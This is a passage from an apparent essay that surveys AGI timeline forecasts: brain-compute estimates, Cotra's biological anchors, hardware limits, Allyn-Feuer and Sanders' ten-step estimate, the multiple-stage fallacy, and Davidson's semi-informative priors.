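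An AI system's proof still draws on published techniques, as human mathematicians' proofs do. Successful proofs also don't show how often AI systems fail, since few people announce the problems a system could not solve. *TheoPhysEval* is useful because it reports the one failure along with the 49 successes.

### Where current systems fall short

AI systems get their best results in fields where someone can check an answer exactly. *ARC-AGI-3* proposes a general rule that reasoning models can automate work in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and if their answers can be checked during training. The paper argues that human reasoning does not depend on domain knowledge in this way. That probably overstates the contrast, since few people reason well about contract law without studying it. But the rule fits the areas where AI systems remain weakest.

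AI systems are still unreliable at physical work. GPT-6.2 Astra failed 39 of its 100 attempts with a simulated humanoid, and a simulation leaves out much of what goes wrong with real machines. Specialised models do better on limited tasks. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that a humanoid running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines. That is still one failure in every 25 attempts, at a task that hardly varies. Plumbing or nursing would be much harder, because every home and every patient is different. If AGI covers only cognitive tasks, a system could qualify without doing this work, but it could not replace all human labour.

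Long projects without supervision are another weakness. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of staff-assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The length of tasks that AI systems can finish has been growing quickly, but a project lasting months contains many such tasks. If a project required five in a row to succeed on the first attempt, an agent with a 46% success rate on each would complete it only about 2% of the time. This is too pessimistic, since agents can notice some of their mistakes and try again, but it shows why people still check the work between steps.

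Landgrebe and Smith say language models are very effective in software engineering if people review their output carefully. They blame unreviewed code for higher maintenance costs and outages, and think models don't account for how the parts of a large system fit together. This complaint is much narrower than their claim that AGI is impossible, and is better supported by experience.

Learning on the job may be the most important gap. A new employee usually learns from a mistake within a few months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, so what it learns from a conversation survives only in its notes or other stored text. GPT-6 Astra learned new games quickly, but each takes a person only minutes. The difference between its standard and adapted scores also shows how much its performance depends on what the surrounding software preserves. No result on the ARC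 tests shows that a model can build up skill over a year of work.

Bouchard considers this lack of adaptation decisive. Bouchard argues that a human who loses a best-of-five match against AlphaStar would win a best-of-100 match spread over a month, because the human would learn the program's weaknesses while the program would learn nothing. In November 2025, Bouchard put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

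Part of that case no longer holds. Bouchard asked why no language model had produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and took this as a sign that they barely generalise, but a language model has since produced such an idea, the spanning-tree method. The argument about slow learning has also weakened, since GPT-6 Astra mastered unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most human testers. This leaves the narrower claim that current systems do not keep learning after release as people do.

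The ARC Prize Foundation took a more moderate view in March 2026, expecting AI to automate much of software engineering and eventually most of the economy, but field by field, as companies paid for data and ways to check answers. It thought that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were still well out of reach. Most AI researchers in a 2025 survey by their main professional association also doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI.

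If the foundation is right, progress will depend on how many fields developers can afford to cover and how quickly the remaining work changes. If models can instead learn to learn, and the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest they partly have, developers will not need to prepare them for every field separately. A good test would be to give a released model an unfamiliar job for several months, without its developer retraining it, and compare its improvement with a new employee's.

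## Estimates based on the brain and evolution

The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, and it can also help estimate how much computation such intelligence might require. Someone who knows how much computation a brain does, and how much it took to produce one, can ask when people will be able to afford the same amount. In 2020, two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, tried to answer this. Joseph Carlsmith estimated the computation in a working brain, and Ajeya Cotra used his result to forecast a date. Both counted in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer, such as multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of them per second.

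### The brain's computing power

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods. The one he relied on most starts from the brain's mechanisms. A human brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each of them roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, matching the whole brain would take between 10^13 and about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this range plausible. There are arguments for higher and lower numbers, and he thinks those for lower numbers are stronger.

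Another method starts with a part of the brain whose job existing programs can roughly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, and scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives these estimates less weight because nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes, and the retina may differ a lot from the rest of the brain. He also used the brain's energy supply to work out an upper limit. The last method uses how fast parts of the brain exchange information, but he did not check the existing estimates of that kind.

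Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He put the chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%. These are estimates of what would be enough, and the minimum could be much lower because a machine might do the same tasks more efficiently. He also stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the question.

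Computers in 2020 already covered the range he favoured. An Nvidia V100 chip did about 10^14 FLOP/s and cost around $10,000. Ten of them would have matched the brain's estimated computing power for about $100,000, but nobody knew what program to run on them. In machine learning, developers get the program by training, which takes far more computation than running the trained program. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as much.

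### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when a developer could first afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This threshold is defined by impact, so it isn't quite the same as AGI.

She first chose six anchors, which are biological quantities to compare with the training of an AI system. The table lists them, with figures from a summary by the research group Epoch AI. Each anchor's weight is the probability she gave to it being the right comparison.

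| Anchor | What training is compared with | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
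| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures were much too low. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, and that the average one did no more computation than a nematode, a tiny worm.

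The genome and neural network anchors need a further step, because they start from the size of a finished model. Cotra used this formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the computation the model does in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much as a person does in a second. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times Carlsmith's central estimate, to allow for the crudeness of the designs available in 2020. P is the number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Neural networks of the time did between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per subjective second, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She settled on about 3×10^14, slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

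K × P^α is the number of pieces of feedback the model needs, which grows with its size. H, the horizon length, is the amount of experience, in subjective seconds, that goes into each piece. Feedback on a prediction of the next word in a text comes almost at once, while feedback on running a business might take years. If a model needs 10^14 pieces of feedback and each takes 1,000 subjective seconds, training takes 10^16 × 10^3 × 10^14, or 10^33 FLOP. If each takes a million seconds, the total is a thousand times larger.

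Cotra called the horizon length H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models trained on short horizons could probably do or speed up more than 5% of economically valuable work, such as customer service. But learning new skills efficiently might need a long horizon, because natural selection shaped such abilities over generations that each lasted years.

She then projected when developers could afford these amounts. She assumed that better methods would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years until it had fallen a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years from 2025 until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

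The probability by a given year is the share of Cotra's weighted range that a developer could afford by then. It came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The calculated median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

In 2022 she moved her median to about 2040. She had come to think that AI systems able to do most AI research would be enough, since they would speed up everything that followed. Automating AI research should take a smaller model and shorter horizons than automating science as a whole.

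### A lifetime of computation

Anyone can check the lifetime anchor by hand. Thirty-two years is about 10^9 seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate a person reaches that age after

**10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP**

Cotra's anchor started at 10^27 FLOP, about a thousand times higher than this figure, and she raised it to 10^28. One reason for going higher, as Epoch AI explains, is that engineers rarely match nature's efficiency. Another is that a low figure would have implied a substantial chance that a training run the size of AlphaStar's could produce a transformative model, and AlphaStar, a StarCraft program, was not transformative.

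Developers passed the bare figure in 2022, when Google trained its language model PaLM with 2.5×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, took about 2.2×10^25 FLOP, or 22 lifetimes. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed the training run for xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known, at roughly 5×10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. Larger runs may exist, since many developers do not publish their figures.

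By most definitions, neither PaLM nor GPT-4 Turbo was an AGI. If 10^24 FLOP is enough for a person, the models' developers lacked something besides computation, most likely know-how. A newborn's brain starts with structure that evolution supplied, and it learns far more from each experience than a language model does. Nobody in 2023 knew how to build a system with those advantages.

A defender of hardware-based forecasts could answer that the brain does more than 10^15 FLOP/s, so the threshold still lies ahead. Carlsmith's range allows some room for this. At 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, which is more than GPT-4 Turbo's training used but less than Grok 4's. Grok 4 would fall short only if the brain did more than 5×10^17 FLOP/s.

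Grok 4 is also direct evidence that computation improves a model less without the best methods. Its developers pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Some observers suspect it lacked improvements in method that rival companies had made.

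### The error in the growth rate

Cotra's forecast was also most wrong about know-how. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a review by John Crox to compare her assumptions with what happened. The comparison uses "effective" computation, which counts halving the operations a method needs as equivalent to doubling the operations available. Her assumptions implied that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

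Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. But she expected better methods to cut the amount of computation required by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and the actual factor was about 3. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow test. Even the study's rate, about 1.7-fold a year, would have been far too low. Later research found much faster progress on difficult tasks than on easy ones like matching AlexNet, where researchers had already made the simple improvements. Cotra had written that she spent less time on the part of the model covering better methods than on any other.

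The error shifts the projected date by about ten years. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is 3×10^11 times that. Closing the gap takes about 21 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, which gives 2041, but about 11 years at 10.7-fold growth, which gives 2031. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected growth to slow and gave weight to anchors that require more compute. Crox put the measured rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, and got 2030 instead of Davidson's 2043.

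By the same arithmetic, the choice of anchor matters less than it seems to. If effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, a requirement a hundred times larger delays the date by only about two years. The blogger Nostalgebraist had rightly objected early on that this elaborate model depended mainly on one or two growth rates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, distrusted the anchors altogether and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation obsolete. No such approach had appeared by 2026, though he was right that 2050 was probably too late an estimate.

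2030 is still not a reliable date, because the amount of computation AGI needs is a guess, even though Crox's growth rates are measured. Grok 4's 5×10^26 FLOP, adjusted for five years of threefold annual improvement, equals about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, so it has already passed Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor too. Sarma and colleagues note that computation-based models now put their central estimates in the 2030s, but that the influential ones still lack independent validation.

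### Evolution and luck

The evolution anchor has the same weakness as Chalmers's evolutionary argument, because observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was. Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an observation selection effect in "How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?" (2012). The anchor looks like the safest of the six because a process of that size did produce human intelligence, but the selection effect weakens that evidence.

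Suppose the universe has 10^20 planets like the early Earth, and intelligence evolves on either one in a thousand of them or one in a trillion. Observers would live on 10^17 planets in the first case and 10^8 in the second, but in both cases all of them would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. So the fact that it evolved on ours is no reason to prefer the first hypothesis. If the second is true, a single simulated run of evolution would use 10^41 FLOP and almost always fail. It would take about a trillion runs, or 10^53 FLOP, to expect one success.

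This reasoning treats each of us as a random draw from the observers who actually exist, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. Under a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, my existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The first hypothesis has a billion times as many inhabited planets, so its odds rise by a factor of a billion, and the selection effect disappears. But this rule favours any theory with a larger population, even when the ordinary evidence is against it. Philosophers have not settled which rule is right.

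Other animals also provide evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. Octopuses solve problems and learn from experience, although their last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. Crows came to use tools on another separate line of descent. We would be here whether or not octopuses had become clever, so the selection effect does not explain their cleverness. Luck could still have played a part in the common ancestor, or in the last stretch of human evolution, since only one lineage developed language and science.

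Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument still largely holds. Cotra's anchor also avoids part of the problem because it starts from the first neurons, so any luck in the origin of life or of complex cells does not affect it. Her figure of 10^41 FLOP is best treated as a high estimate that could still be too low, and her reserve of 10% leaves some room for that. Chalmers's point that designers have foresight is a reason to expect the true figure to be lower.

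### The energy limit

Physics sets a limit on how much computation a brain could possibly be doing. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

**E = kT ln 2**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, E is 1.38×10^−23 × 310 × 0.693, or 3.0×10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which is 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most 7×10^21 bits a second.

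If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that matching the brain requires more computing power than a limit of this kind, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive. Landauer's principle applies only to operations that erase information, and a computer could in theory avoid most of them by keeping every step reversible, though there is no good evidence that neurons compute reversibly.

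If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, it uses about 2×10^−14 joules per operation, roughly seven million times Landauer's minimum. So Landauer's principle does not rule out a machine as efficient as a brain. An AGI also does not have to be that efficient. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 FLOP/s on low-precision numbers and draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs up to seven cents an hour.

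Memory is a harder problem. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storage alone would require 1,250 chips. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network but lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its connections, so he had to regenerate them at every step.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, made memory central to his December 2025 essay "Why AGI Will Not Happen". A chip has to move data to where it does arithmetic, and the time and energy this takes rise steeply with distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic faster and more energy-efficient, but they do much less to improve data movement. Most of a modern chip's area therefore goes to memory, and a chip with far more arithmetic units would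 leave them idle.

Dettmers says that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models, reached their peak performance relative to cost around 2018. Since then, he argues, manufacturers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as faster memory and numbers with fewer digits. AI programs have gone from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit, and there is little left to cut. He expected the gains from better arrangements of chips within a data centre to run out in 2026 or 2027.

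This matters because Dettmers thinks steady progress in every field takes exponentially growing resources. As long as chips improved exponentially, developers got steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without that improvement, the cost grows exponentially, and he gave scaling "maybe one, maybe two more years". He thinks the same pattern applies to ideas, since most new ones refine old ones, so he doubts that a very intelligent machine could escape it by improving itself.

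Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied within days in "Yes, AGI Can Happen". He also leads work on low-level chip software at Together AI, whose *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can do, and the share is often below 10% when a finished model answers users. Developers could recover much of the rest with better software and 4-bit training. Existing models also lag behind the hardware, because developers trained them on older chips, before clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest ones came into use. Fu and Dettmers debated the point in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers again stressed the movement of data and Fu stressed the performance that developers leave unused.

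Fu is right that there is headroom, but it is limited. Going from 20% to full use, which nobody achieves, would give a factor of five, and halving the number of bits might double that. Both are one-off gains of the kind Dettmers describes. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold gain would cover less than a year and a half of growth.

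The figures since then do not support his claim that chips have stopped improving. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while the electrical power supplying it grew 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. Computation per watt therefore rose about 1.8-fold in two years, although some of that gain probably came from replacing old chips. In Crox's comparison, the price of computation fell after 2020 at close to the rate Cotra expected.

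But the same figures show that most of the growth came from building more. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the size of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. This can't continue for long. If OpenAI's power use kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts by the end of 2030, nearly as much as the average electricity use of the United States. Epoch AI adds that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that runs will reach a practical limit of nine months in about 2027.

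Dettmers is also right that arithmetic speed alone is a poor measure of a chip. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 index that compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s.

Dettmers's predictions about timing have been less reliable. As a PhD student, he expected computers to hit their physical limits "within a couple of years" and to fall very far short of the brain. In December 2025 he suspected that progress in AI was levelling off, but in the following months AI systems improved sharply on tests of unfamiliar games, mathematics and physics. He does consider AI useful, and wrote in January 2026 that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text.

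The larger gap in his argument is that the essay never estimates how much computation AGI needs. Rising costs stop a project only if they become unaffordable before it succeeds. His conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which requires physical work as well as cognitive tasks, because he thinks the data for training robots will stay too expensive.

If hardware stalled, a model like Cotra's would still give a date for AGI, but a later one. With no growth in computation and methods still improving threefold a year, closing a hundredfold gap would take about four years instead of two. Four years may be too optimistic, because companies find better methods by running many experiments, and Transformer reports that these also take a great deal of computation. A shortage of chips would therefore slow the improvement in methods as well.

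## Estimates based on obstacles and on past failure

Forecasts based on computing power leave out wars, laws, factories and robots, any of which could delay AGI. One way to estimate AGI's feasibility in practice given such obstacles is to list everything that has to go right and multiply the probabilities. Another is to ignore the details and estimate the chance of success in a field that has gone decades without it.

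### Ten steps to transformative AGI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimated the chance at 0.4% by multiplying the probabilities of ten steps. Allyn-Feuer managed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who had a doctorate in semiconductor physics, worked at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%.

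The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set the cost limit at $25 an hour, including training and any robot body, so a superhuman system that cost $1,000 an hour would not count. They also require the systems to be at work on a large scale by 2043.

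Each probability in their list assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Companies build enough chips and power plants | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay AGI past 2043 | 70% |
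| Early AGIs do not cause such a delay | 90% |
| War does not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Economic depression does not | 95% |

The product is

**0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 0.004**

or 0.4%. The five technical steps multiply to about 1.1%, and the five possible delays to 38%. So a reader who felt certain about all the technology, but accepted the rest of the list, would still forecast only 38%.

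Their doubts about algorithms come from slow progress on tasks they consider far easier than AGI. After a decade of work, programmers could not get a simulated nematode worm, with only 302 neurons, to crawl or eat. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it was "completely obvious" that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. In 2022 there was a worldwide shortage of radiologists. These cases are good evidence that reliable products take longer than demonstrations suggest, but weaker evidence about general reasoning because, as Moravec observed, movement and perception can be harder for machines than work that people find difficult.

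The learning step is about practice in the real world. A chef who adjusts a soufflé recipe after each attempt cannot make a hundred attempts much faster by thinking faster. People take 20 to 30 years to learn skilled work, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected suitable hardware only shortly before 2043. They argue that if AGIs learned at a human pace, the first AGI chemists and lawyers would be ready in about 2073. To be ready by 2043, AGIs would have to learn from simulations, from recordings of people at work, or from many copies practising at once.

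Running cost has the lowest probability on the list. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders prefer 10^20 to 10^21. They point out that imitating one biological neuron took an artificial network of about 1,000 units, and that neurons also compute when they do not fire. They assume that an H100 chip does 10^15 useful FLOP/s and costs $2.50 an hour, so at the lower figure an AGI would have cost

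**(10^20 ÷ 10^15) × $2.50 = $250,000 an hour**

in 2023, and ten times as much at the higher one. They expected computation to become 10 to 100 times cheaper, which would leave software to close most of the gap by needing far less computation than a brain. Nobody knows how much an AGI will need, so they gave equal weight to ten possibilities, ranging from less than a ten-thousandth of a brain's computation to more than 10,000 times as much. Combining these with their forecast for chips gave 16%. Their grid treats four combinations that come to almost exactly $25 an hour as failures, and counting them as successes would raise the 16% to about 25%. Leaving them out is defensible, because the $25 also has to pay for training and robots.

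Several of the other figures come from similar short calculations. For robots to do their share of a tenth of the world's work, factories would have to make about 40 million a year, each lasting 20,000 hours and costing no more than about $200,000. The paper puts the chance of a severe war at 40%, mainly over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline at 75%. Multiplying the two gives a 30% chance of failure at that step.

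Much of the pessimism comes from the definition. AGI that matched people on cognitive tasks, regardless of cost, would not need cheap computation, robots or a huge expansion of chip production. Dropping those three steps leaves 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.38, or about 9%. This figure is rough because the later probabilities assume that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that expensive AGI might well exist by 2043, and that transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

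### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long enough list of steps can make almost anything look unlikely. If ten steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is only 11%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates this with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

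Silver was right to multiply, because the probability that A and B both happen always equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A. But he should have given the later stages higher probabilities, since Trump's early victories were evidence that Trump was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. Arbital suggests that people find it hard to adjust enough for a success they have only imagined.

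A simple example shows how much this can matter. Suppose AGI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and if it is hard, each has a 26% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 58% chance, which is also the geometric mean of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten figures. Multiplying ten of these gives 0.4%. The correct answer is

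**0.5 × 0.9^10 + 0.5 × 0.26^10 ≈ 17%**

which is 40 times higher. Each success makes it more likely that AGI is easy, so the chance of the next step rises from 58% to 76% after one success and to 85% after two.

Arbital adds that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range, that sceptics have a motive to list more stages, and that forecasters forget alternative routes to the outcome. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid the contested convention that Silver listed as the sixth stage. Yudkowsky concludes that forecasters should avoid the method. That goes too far, since listing the steps can reveal requirements that a forecaster overlooked, but the final probability is less trustworthy than the list of steps.

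Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but say they used conditional probabilities. They assumed, for instance, that a world close to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than it otherwise would. They also point out that earlier successes can make later steps less likely, because a country that saw a rival approaching AGI might go to war, and frightened voters might demand regulation.

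They say their steps don't depend on any particular algorithm for AGI. Their one firm technical assumption is that AGI will run on semiconductor transistors, and they put the chance of a replacement technology by 2043 below 1%. That estimate is well supported, since the six major transistor improvements they reviewed took 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to mass production.

Their defence is weaker on whether every step is necessary. They accept that readers who think AGI could transform the world without robots should set the probability of that step to 100%. The risk of delay also depends on when the technology arrives. They assumed that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come in the five years before that date, when even a short delay could make it miss the deadline. If the technology were ready by 2030, a war in 2035 would matter much less.

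### Revising the steps

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to substitute their own probabilities, but predicted that readers would struggle to reach an overall estimate above 10%. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the technical steps.

It bears most directly on running cost. GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations, which would typically take an expert up to a day, cost under $3 each, or less than 40 cents an hour over an eight-hour day. At the chip prices Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used, $3 buys about 4×10^18 FLOP. By their lower estimate, a brain does about 3×10^24 FLOP in eight hours, nearly 700,000 times as much. Cheaper chips since 2023 explain only a small part of the difference. For this kind of work, then, software needs little enough computation to fall in the most favourable of their ten possibilities.

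Other tasks are still expensive. GPT-6 Astra's standard run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $470 a game. If a person takes ten minutes to play a game, that is about $2,800 per hour of human work, over 100 times the $25 limit. The physics results justify a much higher probability than 16%, but they do not show that AI can do nearly all work within that limit.

The learning step also looks easier than it did in 2023. Developers train models on large amounts of text and many practice problems at once, and the resulting models can do expert-level physics without spending decades learning one task after another. They are still weak at learning on the job after release, and it is unclear how well this kind of training works for physical skills.

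The evidence on chip production is less direct. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 95% chance that the world could supply 10 gigawatts for AGI if it needed them, and 67% for 100 gigawatts. In their middle scenario, production of AI chips would have to grow by 36% a year for 15 years. OpenAI's power use rose almost tenfold in two years, to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. That makes 10 gigawatts look easy to reach, but it does not show how fast the world can build chip factories, because one company can expand by outbidding others for chips.

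The table below replaces their figures one at a time, keeping each earlier change. The new probabilities are illustrative.

| Change | Chance of transformative AGI by 2043 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| Running cost: 16% to 80% | 2.0% |
| Learning: 40% to 80% | 4.0% |
| Chips and power: 46% to 90% | 7.8% |
| Algorithms: 60% to 95% | 12% |

Changing three steps multiplies the result by about 20, and changing four takes it past 10%. Faster technical progress would also reduce the risk of delay. If a severe war has a 40% chance of starting within 20 years, and the risk is the same every year, it has about a 12% chance of starting within five. If the chance that such a war causes too long a delay stays at 75%, the probability of avoiding such a delay would rise from 70% to 91%, and the final estimate would rise from 12% to 16%.

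The 0.4% estimate is therefore not robust, even for a reader who accepts the whole list. The remaining doubts are mostly about robots, politics and the amount of hardware, and the AI results of 2025 and 2026 are poor evidence about politics.

### Laplace's rule of succession

A forecaster can also ignore the steps and treat each year of AI research as an attempt that failed. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases while considering how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that before the first trial every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After *n* trials with *s* successes,

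**P(success on the next trial) = (s + 1)/(n + 2)**

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. AI research began as a field in 1956, with a workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failure in all 16 years up to 2036 is

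**65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%**

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, rejected this answer because in 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance within the first ten years rises to more than 99%.

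### Davidson's semi-informative priors

His solution was to choose a more sensible starting probability. A prior is a probability that someone holds before seeing the evidence. Davidson called his "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about how long ambitious projects take, but nothing about how close AI researchers have come. If the chance of success on the first trial is 1/N, then after *n* failures

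**P(success on the next trial) = 1/(N + n/v)**

The number *v* controls how quickly failures lower the estimate, and Davidson usually set it to 1. Laplace's rule is the special case where N is 2 and *v* is 1. When *v* is 1, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials simplifies to *m*/(N + *n* + *m* − 1).

Davidson's preferred first-trial probability was 1/300, within a plausible range of 1/1,000 to 1/100. He based it on several comparisons, all of which he considered weak. Eleven ambitious goals that scientific and technical fields had achieved took a median of 75 years, but counting only successes makes such goals look easier than they are. Well-known mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. Davidson thought another person could reasonably choose a first-trial probability three times higher or lower than his.

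With a start in 1956 and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is

**16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379 ≈ 4.2%**

The start date matters less than the first-trial probability, unless that probability is high:

| First-trial probability | Start in 1650 | Start in 1956 | Start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 3.7% | 12% | 19% |
| 1/100 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 12% |
| 1/300 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
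| 1/1,000 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The count of years without success could start around 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent thought in symbols, or around 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable. Starting in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to save themselves work, would cut the central estimate to 0.2%, but it would also count a Bronze Age year as much as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by the technological progress made in it, the estimate rose back to about 3%.

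Past failure is weak evidence against AGI. Sixty-four years of failure lower a yearly chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364, because a forecaster who started with 1 in 300 would not have expected a 50% chance of success until about 2255. Deutsch's complaint that the field had made no progress in six decades would not change such a forecast much. In Davidson's framework, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 5% must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

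### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He estimated that this total was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole. Faster growth means more trials, and his central estimate for 2036 rose to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run as a trial raised the estimate to 15%, partly because he gave more weight to a late start date.

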